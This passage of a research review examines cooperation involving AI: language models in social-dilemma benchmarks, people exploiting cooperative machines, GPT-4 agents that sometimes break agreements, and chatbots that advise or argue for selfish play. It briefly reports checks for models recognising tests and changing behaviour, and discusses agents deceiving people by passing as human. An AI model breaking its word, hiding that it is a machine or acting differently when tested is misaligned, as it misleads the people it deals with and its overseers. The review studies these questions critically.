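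It isn't clear that the models were meaningfully cooperating. Blue, the cooperative option, always came first in the list, so a model that prefers the first option would look perfectly cooperative. Models did tend to choose the first option in the coordination games of Cobben and colleagues, and shuffling the options lowered their success by 10.5 points. Gao and Raffo also told the models to maximise their own points, which makes constant cooperation with strangers look like a failure to follow the instruction. Gao and Raffo recommend repeating the experiment over independent runs and with differently worded prompts.

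These results need not contradict those from *GT-HarmBench*, because the models and tasks are different. A small model may cooperate because it fails to identify defection as the better strategy for itself. A stronger model can identify it, and whether it then defects depends on its training, which would explain why Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast behave so differently. If so, cooperation by weak models is poor evidence that their successors will cooperate.

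### Is defecting a safety failure?

In an anonymous game played once for points, defecting can be the right answer because it always scores higher, nobody is hurt, and no partner will remember. If a user asks for the best move in such a game, an agent should recommend defecting. People defect in these conditions too, and an agent that always cooperated would be easy to exploit.

This defence doesn't cover all the evidence. Some models in the public-goods game tried to maximise their own tokens without being instructed to. A game with payoffs arguably implies that goal, and many human players would take it that way. But people often give real agents vague instructions, so an agent's default assumptions about how to treat others are a safety question.

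The collapse of cooperation in long games is harder to justify. The models that Liu and colleagues tested had information that put the chance of another round at about 99 per cent, far above the one third that tit-for-tat needs in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A model that stays in mutual defection under these conditions has misread the task and is doing badly by its own standard as well as by everyone else's.

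A more useful test is whether a model's behaviour changes for good reasons. Removing the story from a scenario removes the people who would be harmed, so a model can reasonably become more willing to defect. Adding numbers to the story doesn't change who is at risk or what choices are available, yet it made several models much less cooperative. People cooperated more with partners they would meet again, while most of the small open models did not. Failures like these are more worrying than defection in a puzzle because they suggest that whether a model cooperates or defects doesn't depend on the features of the situation that should matter.

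### From scenarios to real decisions

The stories in *GT-HarmBench* most closely resemble real use in which a person asks a chatbot for advice. An official could plausibly describe a dilemma in a few paragraphs and ask which option to take. The results are fairly consistent, since models gave their usual answer in 92 per cent of repeated trials. Another language model checked the written reasoning of ten models and found signs in only 0.34 per cent of cases that they had recognised a test and changed their behaviour. This makes it less likely that the models deliberately behaved well because they were being tested, although their written reasoning may not include everything that affected their answers.

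The stories leave out most of what a real adviser could do. An adviser to the defence minister could suggest inspections, a limited first step, a treaty with other states or a private message to the rival. In the scenario, the minister must choose one of two options at the same moment as the rival, and the model cannot ask a question. A model that chooses to speed up deployment might have recommended negotiation had that been an option, and one that chooses limits might give different advice after the rival broke its word.

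Cobben and colleagues score the total payoff of both states, but the model's principal is only the minister of one. If the model recommends limits and the rival speeds up, the minister gets the worst result. Speeding up can therefore be the correct advice from a model loyal to the minister, but if both states do it, they end up in an arms race. The benchmark captures this shared loss, which a test of loyalty leaves out, but a model can score low without having failed its user.

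In Gathering, cooperation was a pattern over a thousand steps that no single choice could show. The same is true for agents that act over weeks. A model that answers "limit" in a story has made one choice, and we can't infer from it how the model would carry out a long project in which others kept responding to it. We also can't infer from a model's results against copies of itself how it would do with agents unlike itself. When Cobben and colleagues paired different models, success fell by 6 percentage points on average, and the most cooperative models bore most of the loss.

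## People who take advantage of a cooperative machine

People can also take advantage of a cooperative machine. A driver who would let another person merge may push past a self-driving car, knowing that it will brake. The car drives safely and lawfully, but its passenger arrives late.

People cooperate less with machines than with one another, a gap researchers call the machine penalty. The remedy depends on whether fear or greed causes it. People who fear that a machine won't cooperate need assurance that it will, but the same assurance would encourage greedy people to take advantage of the machine.

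### Distrust or exploitation?

In *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) tested both explanations in nine online experiments with 1,975 people in the United States. Each person played one game, once, with either an anonymous person or an AI, and was paid 50 cents plus up to $2 more. The AI was a simple program that cooperated as often as people in the same game had cooperated with one another. In most of the experiments, the researchers told participants, truthfully, that the AI's developers wanted it to respond to outcomes much as people do.

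The four games were the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken, the Stag Hunt and the Trust game. Players in the Prisoner's Dilemma could score 100, 70, 30 or 0 points, roughly in proportion to 4, 3, 1 and 0. In the Trust game, the first player could either end the game with 30 points each or let the second player decide. The second player could then give both players 70 points or take 100 and leave the first player with nothing.

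| Game | Cooperated with a person | Cooperated with an AI | Expected a person to cooperate | Expected an AI to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, first player | 74% | 78% | 56% | 55% |
| Trust, second player | 75% | 34% | 79% | 83% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 49% | 36% | 59% | 52% |
| Chicken | 69% | 56% | 67% | 70% |
| Stag Hunt | 86% | 80% | 78% | 79% |

In the Trust game, 75 per cent of second players cooperated when the first player was a person, but only 34 per cent did when it was an AI. Distrust cannot explain this gap, because the second player knew that the first had already cooperated. In the other games, players chose without knowing what their partner would do, but their expectations of people and AIs did not differ significantly. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, among players who expected their partner to cooperate, 71 per cent cooperated with a person and 54 per cent with an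 AI. In Chicken, the figures were 73 and 57 per cent.

The Stag Hunt helps to separate the explanations because defecting on a cooperator earned 50 points, while cooperating with one earned 100. People who distrusted the AI would still have defected, since a cooperator whose partner defects gets nothing. So would people who wanted to beat the machine even if they earned less themselves, since defecting on a cooperator leaves the partner with zero. Most people cooperated, and the difference between 86 and 80 per cent was not statistically significant. First players in the Trust game, who could gain only by relying on their partner, also took that risk with an AI as often as with a person.

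The evidence for exploitation comes mainly from the second players in the Trust game, where the gap of 41 percentage points is far too large to be chance. The gaps of about 13 points in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken are less certain, because Karpus and colleagues used one-sided tests, which look for a difference only in the predicted direction. With two-sided tests, both results would fall just short of the usual standard of significance. The Stag Hunt result does not rule out distrust on its own, because with about 100 people in each group, it is compatible with a gap of up to 16 points.

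### The role of guilt

A second player might feel that a first player who cooperates in the Trust game only wants the 70 points and deserves no thanks. Karpus and colleagues therefore designed a game called Reciprocity, in which one player does the other a clear favour. The first player can end the game or continue. If the game continues, the second player can take a safe payoff or give the first player the final decision, although the second player has nothing to gain from this. If given that decision, the first player can split the money at $1 each, or take $2 and leave the second player with nothing.

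At the first step, 86 per cent of people continued when their partner was a person and 91 per cent when it was an AI, which makes sense only if they expected a favour from their partner. When they got it, 43 per cent shared with a person and 22 per cent with an AI. Those who took everything reported feeling less guilty if their partner was an AI.

Guilt could produce the whole pattern without any difference in trust. Enough guilt makes defecting on a cooperator worth less than cooperating, as it did for the learning agents that Hughes and colleagues studied. If people feel that guilt only towards other people, defecting on a cooperative machine is still worth more than cooperating with it. The survey fits this explanation but does not prove it, because people reported their feelings only after choosing, and those who would have felt guiltiest had probably shared the money.

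In a follow-up study, *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) had 600 people in Japan play the Trust game and the Prisoner's Dilemma, with translated instructions and similar payments. They had predicted that people in Japan would also exploit the AI, though perhaps less than Americans did. Instead, people in Japan cooperated equally with AIs and people, and they felt much the same about exploiting either, whereas Americans felt bad about exploiting people but not machines.

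Guilt and exploitation varied together, as the explanation predicts. But the researchers compared only two countries, which differ in many other ways, and collected the American data in 2019 and the Japanese data in 2021. The result still shows that the machine penalty is not a fixed human reaction, so the same agent could do well in one country and poorly in another.

### Does anyone lose when people exploit a machine?

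In most of the 2021 experiments, the instructions did not mention anyone who would receive the AI's earnings, so exploiting it may have harmed no one. With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, a person who defects on a cooperative machine gets 4 points instead of 3. This raises total welfare by 1 if nobody receives the machine's points. But if the machine acts for a user, that user gets 0 points instead of 3, and total welfare falls from 6 to 4.

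Karpus and colleagues tested this by telling some participants that the AI's earnings would go to the institution it represented. People still exploited it in the Trust game. In Chicken, cooperation rose. The researchers attribute the rise partly to weaker exploitation and partly to greater caution during the pandemic. People also find it easier to take from an unnamed institution than from a passenger who is visibly late for work. The researchers say that further studies should use machines whose earnings matter to someone else. The lack of such machines is the biggest gap between their experiments and agents that act for users.

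### Agents that talk, and sometimes break their word

The AI in those experiments could not talk to its partner. In *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024), 1,152 students in China played a Prisoner's Dilemma with GPT-4 agents or with one another. Everyone played ten rounds with a new partner each time, and each partner sent two messages before choosing.

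Each agent had one of three characters. A cooperative agent was told to care about its partner's payoff as well as its own, and a selfish agent was told to care only about its own. A fair agent was told to maximise its own payoff but also value fairness, while putting its own interests somewhat ahead of its partner's. No agent was told to cooperate, defect or break a promise. The table shows the results for the half of the students who knew from the start whether they were playing with people or machines.

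| Partner | Rounds with an agreement to cooperate | Agreements the student broke | Agreements the agent broke | Students' cooperation compared with a human partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 75.5% | 45.2% | – | – |
| Fair agent | 87.5% | 56.8% | 9.6% | 3.8 points lower (not significant) |
| Cooperative agent | 81.1% | 68.2% | 0% | 16.9 points lower |
| Selfish agent | 79.7% | 79.2% | 71.7% | 26.5 points lower |

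The fair agents were the only ones that students cooperated with about as much as they did with people. The cooperative agents kept every agreement, and students rated them more trustworthy, likeable and fair than any other partner. But the students also broke more than two-thirds of their agreements with these agents and rated them the least intelligent. Karpus and colleagues had found the same pattern of high trust and low cooperation in the Trust game.

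Fair agents did not fully remove the penalty, since students still broke more agreements with them than with people. But students also reached agreements with fair agents more often. Multiplying the rates at which students made and kept agreements shows that they did both in about 41 per cent of rounds with people, 38 per cent with fair agents and 26 per cent with cooperative agents.

It is not obvious why an agent that sometimes breaks its word should get more cooperation. A student gained 10 points by defecting against a cooperator (80 instead of 70) and 30 by defecting against a defector (40 instead of 10), so a less reliable partner makes defecting more attractive. Partners also changed every round, so no agent could punish a student for an earlier defection.

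Wang and colleagues suggest that the fair agents set a norm by acting like people who are willing to cooperate but refuse to be taken advantage of. Students who played with fair agents gave the highest estimates of how often other students cooperated, and these estimates best predicted whether a student cooperated. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not vary promise-breaking on its own. The three kinds of agent also differed in what they wrote and how they chose, so any of these differences could have affected how often students cooperated.

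Another problem is that everyone in a session had the same kind of partner. The students who knew they were playing with fair agents were in Xi'an, while those in the other three informed groups were in Kunming. Differences between the students could explain part of the result.

### Hiding that the partner is a machine

The other half of the students knew only that their partners might be people or machines. In these groups, cooperation was just 6.3 points lower with cooperative agents than with people, and the difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests. The finding that only fair agents elicit as much cooperation as people do therefore depends partly on people knowing that they face a machine.

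Earlier experiments also suggest that people cooperate less when they are told their partner is a machine. Karpus and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Crandall and colleagues in which algorithms learned to get people to cooperate in repeated games, but only while the people believed their partner was human. A 2019 study by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues found that cooperation fell sharply once people knew they were playing with a machine.

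An agent could therefore protect its user by passing as a person, but this would deceive everyone it dealt with. It might also harm people who have no agent, because, as Karpus and colleagues warn, people who are unsure whether a partner is human may start to treat real people as they treat machines. The deception may also fail. Wang and colleagues found that students who had not been told whether their partners were machines could usually identify them correctly when asked afterwards, although the agents had instructions not to reveal it.

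### One conversation before a repeated game

In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) studied a repeated game, in which cooperating can benefit even a selfish player. At two British universities, 234 people played seven repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas, most of them with GPT-5.2 and the rest with one another. The payoffs were 37, 30, 17 and 0, and each game had an 80 per cent chance of continuing after each round. People who played with GPT-5.2 knew it was an AI.

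| Partner and conversation | Rounds in which the person cooperated |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, no conversation | 49% |
| GPT-5.2, one conversation before each game | 84% |
| GPT-5.2, conversation before every round | 85% |
| Another person, conversation before every round | 76% |

Without conversation, many people again defected against a cooperative machine. GPT-5.2 cooperated in the first round of at least 98 per cent of games, while people did so in 50 to 65 per cent. Cooperation broke down in 64 per cent of the games, and the person almost always defected first.

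Defecting was also a poor strategy. GPT-5.2 mostly played like tit-for-tat, and a game lasted five rounds on average. Against tit-for-tat, a person who always cooperates can expect 5 × 30 = 150 points. A person who always defects gets 37 points in the first round and 17 in each later round, for an expected total of 37 + 4 × 17 = 105.

A single conversation could correct this mistake. In 98 per cent of the conversations held once before a game, GPT-5.2 stated a rule for how it would respond to its partner's choices. People could then see that it meant to cooperate but would retaliate if they did not. Much of their later cooperation may therefore have come from prudence rather than consideration for a machine, which would explain why this result differs from those of the one-shot games. People may also have felt bound by what they had agreed in the conversation, and the experiment does not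 separate the two effects.

Anwar and Georgalos found no sign of a machine penalty once people could talk. Cooperation was 8 points higher with GPT-5.2 than with another person, but the difference was of borderline statistical significance and shrank to 3 points in the last three games. No group of people played one another without talking, so the experiment cannot show whether the 49 per cent reflects a penalty or just the difficulty of cooperating in silence. The group that could not talk and the group with human partners were also at a different university from the other two groups, which could account for some of the differences.

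People may also have used different strategies with different partners. The researchers estimate that the most common strategy was tit-for-tat with another person, and to always cooperate with GPT-5.2 when the two talked before every round. But these strategies differ only after someone has defected, and only 16 per cent of rounds in the games with GPT-5.2 came after a defection, so the estimates are uncertain.

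### One machine among several people

In larger groups, it can be hard to exploit a machine without also hurting people. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation* (Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut, 2026) studied a public-goods game with three people and one bot in each group. In each of ten rounds, every player received 100 tokens and chose how many to put into a pot, which was multiplied by 1.5 and shared equally. The bot contributed everything, nothing, or the group's average from the previous round. Some groups believed the bot was a person, while others knew it was an AI.

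The label made almost no difference. Average contributions differed by 0.4 tokens, and the researchers could rule out a difference of more than 5, a limit they chose after registering their study plan. The true uncertainty is probably somewhat larger, because their analysis did not fully allow for group members' influence on one another. People contributed more when the rest of their group had contributed more in the previous round, and their own earlier contributions also predicted what they gave. The bot's strategy had no significant effect.

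The payoffs suggest one reason. Each contributed token returns 0.375 tokens to every player, so a person who contributes one loses 0.625 tokens, while the other two people gain 0.75 between them. Even without the bot's share, the three people together receive 1.125 tokens for each one contributed. They therefore face a social dilemma among themselves whether the fourth player is a bot or a person, and anyone who contributes nothing in order to exploit the bot also exploits the other two people.

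Players also saw only the group's total, so they could not tell how much the bot had given. Mutzner and colleagues therefore limit their conclusion to groups in which nobody can trace individual contributions. They cite a 2025 study by Makovi and colleagues that did find a machine penalty in groups whose members believed all their partners were machines.

The experiments disagree less than their headline results suggest. People exploited machines most when they dealt with a single machine only once and no other person appeared to lose. When they expected to deal with the machine again, or when the group included other people, they had reasons to cooperate even if they didn't care about the machine. But the experiments differ in country, year and type of AI, and none of them varied all these conditions together.

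### Should an agent always cooperate with people?

The American results show how an agent that always cooperates could leave its user worse off. Suppose people cooperate with an agent 36 per cent of the time, as they did in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect; if only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other player gets 0. An agent that always cooperates earns its user an average of 3 × 0.36 = 1.08 points. An agent that always defects earns 2.08, but the two players' combined average falls from 4.72 to 2.72.

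People might also cooperate less in response to agents that defect, which would make both sides worse off. Karpus and colleagues describe how this could happen more slowly, as machines that learn from their dealings with people come to expect less cooperation and offer less in return. A learning agent might also discover how to exploit people. If companies and legislators advertise that AI is always benevolent, they may encourage people to take advantage of it.

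The fair agents drew more cooperation than the cooperative agents but broke almost one agreement in ten, and some of the people they let down may have been about to keep their side. A developer who tested agents for honesty would reject the fair agent and approve the cooperative one, even though people treated the cooperative one worse. The experiment did not isolate the effect of broken promises, so it would be hard to justify making agents less honest on this evidence.

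An agent can be honest about retaliating, as GPT-5.2 usually was, and still retaliate too much. Without conversation, GPT-5.2 almost always punished a defection, and in about six cases in ten it kept punishing until the game ended. People forgave more readily. If an agent reacted this way to a misunderstanding, its user could lose a valuable relationship, and the other person would keep being punished for it.

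Threats can also be empty. Anwar and Georgalos found that when the two sides talked before every round, speakers who had threatened to punish defection did so only half the time when their partner defected. They describe this as a finding about their participants, but people made threats in fewer than 2 per cent of these conversations, so it must mostly reflect what GPT-5.2 did. An agent that often fails to carry out its threats may teach people to ignore them.

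When people deal with an agent repeatedly, the most promising design is one that states a simple rule, keeps to it and forgives quickly. The GPT-5.2 experiment supports stating a rule, since one conversation was enough to raise cooperation. It did not test whether a more forgiving agent would do as well, or whether people would exploit its forgiveness.

A stated rule does little in one-off encounters because the agent never gets a chance to retaliate, so someone else has to give people a reason to cooperate. According to Mutzner and colleagues, Makovi and colleagues found that people cooperated more with partners they believed were machines when group members could punish one another, but still less than with humans. That gap closed only when members could also reward one another. Similarly, if traffic police fine drivers who force a self-driving car to brake, the car does not have to become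 aggressive to protect its passenger.

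## AI assistance that weakens cooperation between people

AI can also change a dilemma between people when it assists them without being a player itself. When two drivers meet on a narrow road, usually one pulls over, the other waves in thanks, and next time they may swap roles. If each car can avoid a crash on its own, neither driver needs the other's courtesy. Both drivers are safer, but they may stop giving way.

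### Two cars on one road

Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis (2023), in *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans*, tested this with 150 pairs of people in the United States. Each person drove a small robot car over the internet, watching through a camera on the car. The two cars started at opposite ends of a single road and drove towards each other. A driver could leave the road to let the other car past, but doing so cut their speed by 75 per cent.

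Each pair played ten rounds. A driver's bonus for a round started at $1.50 and shrank until the car reached the far end. Drivers who crashed or took more than 30 seconds got nothing for that round.

This is a version of Chicken. A clear run along the road is worth *b*. A driver who swerves loses time worth *c*, and so gets *b* − *c*. With automatic steering, two cars that both drive straight no longer crash, because both swerve at the last moment. Each driver then gets *b* − *c*\*, where *c*\* is the loss from an automatic swerve. The table gives one driver's payoff, using *b* = 10, *c* = 4 and *c*\* = 3 as an example.

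| This driver's choice | Other driver goes straight | Other driver swerves |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight, manual driving | 0 | *b* = 10 |
| Go straight, automatic steering | *b* − *c*\* = 7 | *b* = 10 |
| Swerve, with or without the aid | *b* − *c* = 6 | *b* − *c* = 6 |

In manual driving, each driver does best by doing the opposite of what the other does. If both swerve, they get 6 each and nobody uses the road. If they take turns giving way, each gets 10 in one round and 6 in the next, an average of *b* − *c*/2 = 8. Turn-taking is also stable, in that neither driver gains by breaking the pattern, even in the last round. A driver who expects the other to go straight gets 6 for swerving and 0 for crashing.

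The main experiment used 240 of the participants and compared four kinds of car. The manual car only warned its driver of an obstacle. The second kind also braked to a stop once when it came close to the other car. The third steered off the road by itself at the last moment, and the fourth could both brake and steer in these ways. In half the pairs, the drivers could also send each other two fixed messages, "Go ahead." and "Thank you!" Both drivers in a pair had the same equipment and knew it.

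### Fewer crashes, but no turn-taking

| Assistance | One driver gave way (no messaging) | Turn-taking (no messaging) | Turn-taking (with messaging) | How often drivers sent a message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (manual) | 34.6% | 5.3% | 24.7% | 42.3% |
| Automatic braking | 48.6% | 7.3% | 32.0% | 27.7% |
| Automatic steering | 4.7% | 0% | 0% | 15.3% |
| Braking and steering | similar to braking | 5.3% | 5.3% | 17.7% |

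Automatic steering reduced crashes, which ended 10.7 per cent of rounds when people drove manually and could not send messages. It also nearly stopped drivers from giving way themselves. In 96 to 97 per cent of cases, they had not swerved by the time the warning came, and most then let the car swerve for them. No pair with only automatic steering took turns, whether or not they could send messages.

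Turn-taking needs two steps, and the steering aid interfered with both. First, one driver has to give way early enough for the other to notice and drive on. Drivers with the aid approached faster, so even when one swerved first, it was usually too late for the other to benefit. Then the other driver has to give way in return. This was more likely when the two had exchanged messages, but drivers with the aid sent few, and many of these arrived after the cars had passed each other.

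Automatic braking, by contrast, supported reciprocity. It slowed the cars and gave drivers time to work out who would yield, but left the decision to them. More drivers gave way, although the small rise in turn-taking without messaging could have been due to chance. On its own, the other aid made driving safer, but braking did not significantly reduce crashes.

Shirado and colleagues also classified how selfishly people drove. Purely self-interested driving rose from 13.6 per cent of cases with manual driving to 79.3 per cent with automatic steering. The increase overstates any change in the drivers' attitudes, because the researchers did not count an automatic swerve as a favour to the other driver. A considerate person who trusted the automatic steering to swerve would also be classified as self-interested.

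### Does the aid create a Prisoner's Dilemma?

According to Shirado and colleagues, automatic steering turns Chicken into a Prisoner's Dilemma when *c*\* is no greater than *c*. Going straight then becomes the safe choice. In the example, a driver who goes straight earns 7 instead of 6 if the other driver also goes straight, and 10 instead of 6 if the other swerves.

But a Prisoner's Dilemma also requires that both players do better when both cooperate than when both defect. If cooperating means swerving, that condition fails, because each driver gets 6 when both swerve and 7 when both go straight. No value of *c*\* can satisfy both conditions, because going straight is always better for the individual only if *c*\* is below *c*, and both swerving is better for the pair only if *c*\* is above *c*.

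The claim can be rescued by treating turn-taking as cooperation. Suppose each driver either takes turns or always goes straight. When a turn-taker meets a driver who always goes straight, the turn-taker swerves in every second round, and both cars swerve automatically in the rounds between. The average payoffs per round are:

| This driver's strategy | Other driver takes turns | Other driver always goes straight |
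|---|---|---|
| Take turns | *b* − *c*/2 = 8 | *b* − (*c* + *c*\*)/2 = 6.5 |
| Always go straight | *b* − *c*\*/2 = 8.5 | *b* − *c*\* = 7 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Always going straight earns a driver half a point more whatever the other driver does, but if both do it, each gets 7 instead of the 8 they would get by taking turns. The result holds only if *c*\* lies between *c*/2 and *c*. If an automatic swerve loses a driver less than half as many points as a manual one, two drivers who always go straight do better than two who take turns, so there is no dilemma.

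The aid also makes turn-taking more fragile. In manual driving, the driver whose turn it is to swerve wants to do so to avoid a crash. With the aid, that driver gets 6 points for swerving instead of 7 for going straight, and benefits from swerving only if the other driver later swerves in return. If each driver refuses to give way again once the other has broken the pattern, turn-taking is worthwhile as long as the chance of another round is always at least one third. In the experiment, everyone knew that the tenth round was the last, so a selfish driver had no reason to swerve in it.

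### Did the drivers lose anything?

Among pairs who could send messages, drivers with automatic steering earned more per round ($0.654) than manual drivers ($0.558). They also earned more than the manual drivers who took turns. This means either that *c*\* was less than half of *c*, or that turn-taking had costs missing from the payoff table, such as slowing down to see what the other driver would do.

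The aid could plausibly raise earnings even with the example's less favourable numbers. Suppose two manual drivers cannot coordinate, and each swerves at random 60 per cent of the time. This is an equilibrium, because swerving and going straight then both earn 6 points on average, but the cars crash in 16 per cent of rounds. Automatic steering raises such a pair's earnings from 6 points each to 7, but lowers those of a pair that would have taken turns from 8 to 7. The aid therefore raises average earnings if fewer than half of pairs would have taken turns without it. In the experiment, manual drivers took turns in only about a quarter of rounds even when they could send messages.

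The drivers may have cared about more than money. Those who earned more were more satisfied with their own driving, but not with their partners or cars. Drivers were happier with a partner who gave way to them. Shirado and colleagues describe the lower earnings in manual driving as a surcharge of 14.7 per cent for the chance to reciprocate. But participants could not choose which car to drive, so the experiment does not show that anyone would willingly pay it.

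The combination of braking and steering gives the best evidence of a real loss. The researchers made an automatic swerve slower than a manual one in these cars, so *c*\* was greater than *c* and pairs could earn the most by taking turns. Even with messaging, pairs took turns in only 5.3 per cent of rounds, compared with 24.7 per cent in manual driving. They also took longer to reach the goal than manual drivers.

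The researchers suggest that people who cannot crash into each other stop seeing the meeting as a shared problem. A simpler possibility is that people may have coordinated less because they had less to gain from it. If *c*\* is 5, a driver with the aid who faces someone going straight gains only 1 point by swerving (6 instead of 5), while a manual driver gains 6. The aid would have caused the drop in coordination under either explanation, but it would have weakened a social norm only under the first.

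### After the aid is switched off

To test whether a weakened norm would recover as soon as automatic steering was gone, Shirado and colleagues had the remaining 60 people use it in only the first or last five of their ten rounds. Drivers who gained it halfway through quickly stopped giving way. Those who lost it did not start giving way significantly more often than pairs who kept it, and their speed and use of messages did not change much either.

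This suggests that the social effect can outlast the aid, but only 15 pairs lost the aid, and the researchers watched them for five more rounds. A recovery could have gone undetected in so few pairs. The result also doesn't show whether norms had changed or people were repeating a habit that had worked. Drivers who meet new partners every day might recover faster, or might never develop turn-taking at all.

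A follow-up, *Realism Drives Interpersonal Reciprocity but Yields to AI-Assisted Egocentrism* (Shirado, Shimizu and colleagues, 2025), compared the robot cars with cars in a virtual world. The 240 participants drove with or without automatic steering, and with or without messaging.

| Cars and messaging | Turn-taking without steering aid | Turn-taking with steering aid | Crashes without steering aid |
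|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual, no messaging | 15.3% | 0% | 18.7% |
| Virtual, messaging | 17.3% | 0% | 22.7% |
| Real, no messaging | 4.7% | 0% | 11.3% |
| Real, messaging | 24.7% | 0% | 10.7% |

The aid again reduced crashes and raised earnings. Among drivers of virtual cars without messaging, it raised earnings by about $1.23 over ten rounds. Drivers' comments fit these results. One driver with the aid "wasn't really concerned about the other driver", while another without it said, "We took turns staying on the road."

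The follow-up is only partly independent confirmation of the 2023 results. Its results for real cars nearly match the earlier ones, and the plan for that part dates from 2022, so the new evidence comes mainly from the virtual cars. In that part, 30 pairs drove 300 rounds in total with automatic steering and never took turns, so the effect of the aid is hard to dismiss as chance. The differences between real and virtual cars are less certain, because the main analysis treated all 1,200 rounds as separate observations even though each pair produced ten of them.

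### How far the result reaches

Real traffic may seldom resemble this game. *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic* (2025), a study of roads shared by self-driving and human-driven cars, reports social dilemmas in about 4 per cent of lane changes for the active vehicle and 11 per cent for the passive one. Most were Stag Hunts or Prisoner's Dilemmas, and Chicken was rare. Drivers on a busy road also rarely meet the same person ten times, and a real crash can kill, while a crash in the experiment cost at most $1.50. The experiment therefore gives no reason to remove steering aids from cars.

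Both drivers in a pair also had the same aid. If only one car swerved automatically to avoid a crash, the other driver could rely on that and go straight every time. With the example's payoffs, the driver without the aid would get 10 and the driver with it 7. Self-driving cars may face this kind of exploitation, but the experiment did not test it.

The steering aid follows one fixed rule, to swerve when an obstacle is close, and many people would hesitate to call it AI. Because only the drivers adapted, the experiment cannot show how a learning agent would behave in the same position, or how often such agents would make people less cooperative.

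It can show how an assistant changes its users' incentives. If the other driver's behaviour stays the same, the steering aid leaves its user at least as well off as before, since it only replaces a crash with a swerve. A manufacturer that tested the aid against drivers with fixed habits would find fewer crashes and no drawback. Any loss comes from both drivers changing their behaviour once they have the aid, just as the two restaurant assistants cause a loss only when both hoard.

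A learning agent would face the same incentives. With the steering aid, if the other car swerves with probability *q*, going straight earns 7 + 3*q* and swerving earns 6, so a simple learner without memory always moves towards going straight. Without the aid, going straight earns 10*q*, which beats swerving only when *q* is above 0.6. An agent that remembered its partner and valued later rounds could learn to take turns instead, but it might also learn which drivers always yield.

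The contrast with braking suggests that designers have some choice. In the talk *AI-Powered Individualism and Relational AI*, Shirado (2025) used the term "AI-powered individualism" for cases in which people avoid conflict without being willing to coordinate. He proposes designing assistants around the relationship between people rather than each person separately. In one example, an assistant uses information about both people in a conversation to suggest chat messages.

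### When other people might be using AI

People may also cooperate less because they suspect that others have an AI assistant. *Cooperation and Coordination When Others May Use AI* (Atella-Suri and Kube, 2026) studied this with 241 people from the University of Bonn's participant pool, who played two games once each in groups of four.

The first was a public-goods game. Each player had 20 tokens, and every token in the common pot paid 0.4 coins to each of the four members. A contributor therefore lost 0.6 coins on each token while the group gained. Each player earned 32 coins if everyone contributed all their tokens and 20 if nobody contributed.

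In the second game, players divided 20 hours between a private project and a group project. Everyone received 1.6 coins for each hour the lowest contributor gave to the group project, so any hours beyond that minimum were wasted. This is a larger version of the Stag Hunt.

In the first condition, participants could not use AI and knew that the others in their group could not either. In the second, participants could not use AI but were told that some of the others in their group might. In the third, participants could use AI, which made the statement in the second condition true. The main comparison is between the first two conditions.

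| Measure | Nobody may use AI | Others may use AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average contribution to the pot (out of 20 tokens) | 9.53 | 7.39 |
| Average effort in the group project (out of 20 hours) | 12.62 | 10.40 |
| Share who gave more when others gave more | 73% | 80% |
| Share who never contributed | 12% | 13% |

When others might use AI, contributions fell by 22 per cent and effort by 18 per cent. With average contributions, each group member would earn 24.4 coins from the public-goods game, compared with 25.7 if nobody could use AI. Atella-Suri and Kube had predicted the fall in contributions, but they expected effort to rise because they thought AI would help people see the benefit of coordinating.

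The size of both effects is uncertain. The published averages and spreads imply 95 per cent ranges from about zero to 4.4 tokens or hours. The instructions may also have annoyed participants by telling them that others might be allowed to use AI when they were not. Annoyance can't be the whole explanation, because people who could use AI also contributed little, 7.06 tokens on average. But some of them may have followed a chatbot's advice.

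The share of conditional cooperators, who give more when others give more, did not change significantly. Most people were still willing to reciprocate, though a little less strongly. For each extra token others gave on average, conditional cooperators gave about 0.94 tokens more when nobody could use AI and 0.80 more when others might use it. They also felt less close to group members who might use AI.

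Lower expectations seem to explain the fall in effort better than the fall in contributions. After adjusting for what people expected of others and considered appropriate, the gap in effort shrank from 2.2 hours to 0.4, but the gap in contributions remained about 2.5 tokens. So in the first game, people gave less even when they expected as much from others. This evidence is only suggestive, because participants reported their beliefs after choosing and may have changed them to fit their choices.

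Other evidence is mixed. Shen and colleagues (2025) gave some players AI assistance in the Trust game and the Prisoner's Dilemma, and found no significant change in overall cooperation. According to Atella-Suri and Kube, however, players without assistance in that study saw those with it as more competitive and less warm. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026), a review of a wider range of experiments, concludes that AI does not consistently weaken or strengthen cooperation.

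### Is the suspicion justified?

People may be right to expect selfish play from those who use AI, depending on the chatbot. Atella-Suri and Kube asked each of two chatbots for advice 100 times per game. In the public-goods game, ChatGPT 5.3 Instant recommended contributing nothing 95 times. Gemini 3 Fast did so 43 times and recommended contributing everything 54 times. In the group project, ChatGPT recommended no effort 81 times, and Gemini recommended the maximum 95 times. If even one member followed ChatGPT's usual advice, the whole group would get no return from that project.

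People do act on such advice, at least when a chatbot argues for it. In *AI Persuasive Framing in Collective Dilemmas*, Møller, Galdeman and colleagues (2026) had 1,283 people play a five-round game about preventing a flood, usually in groups of five. Each player received 10 tokens a round, and the group had to contribute an average of 6 per player. If it fell short, there was an 80 per cent chance that everyone would lose the tokens they had kept. In some groups, players chose a contribution, talked to an AI assistant for at least 30 seconds, and could then change it.

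Assistants that argued for cooperation raised contributions, but the effect faded after the first few rounds. Assistants that argued for selfishness had a larger and longer-lasting effect, especially when they tailored their arguments to how the player liked to share money. The researchers instructed these assistants to promote selfishness, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary chatbots give such advice.

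Selfish advice can also be bad for the person who receives it. If four players contribute 6 tokens each, the fifth can reach the required total by contributing 6 and keep 4 for certain. If the assistant persuades the fifth player to contribute nothing, that player keeps all 10 tokens only if the flood does not come, and the expected payoff is 2 tokens.

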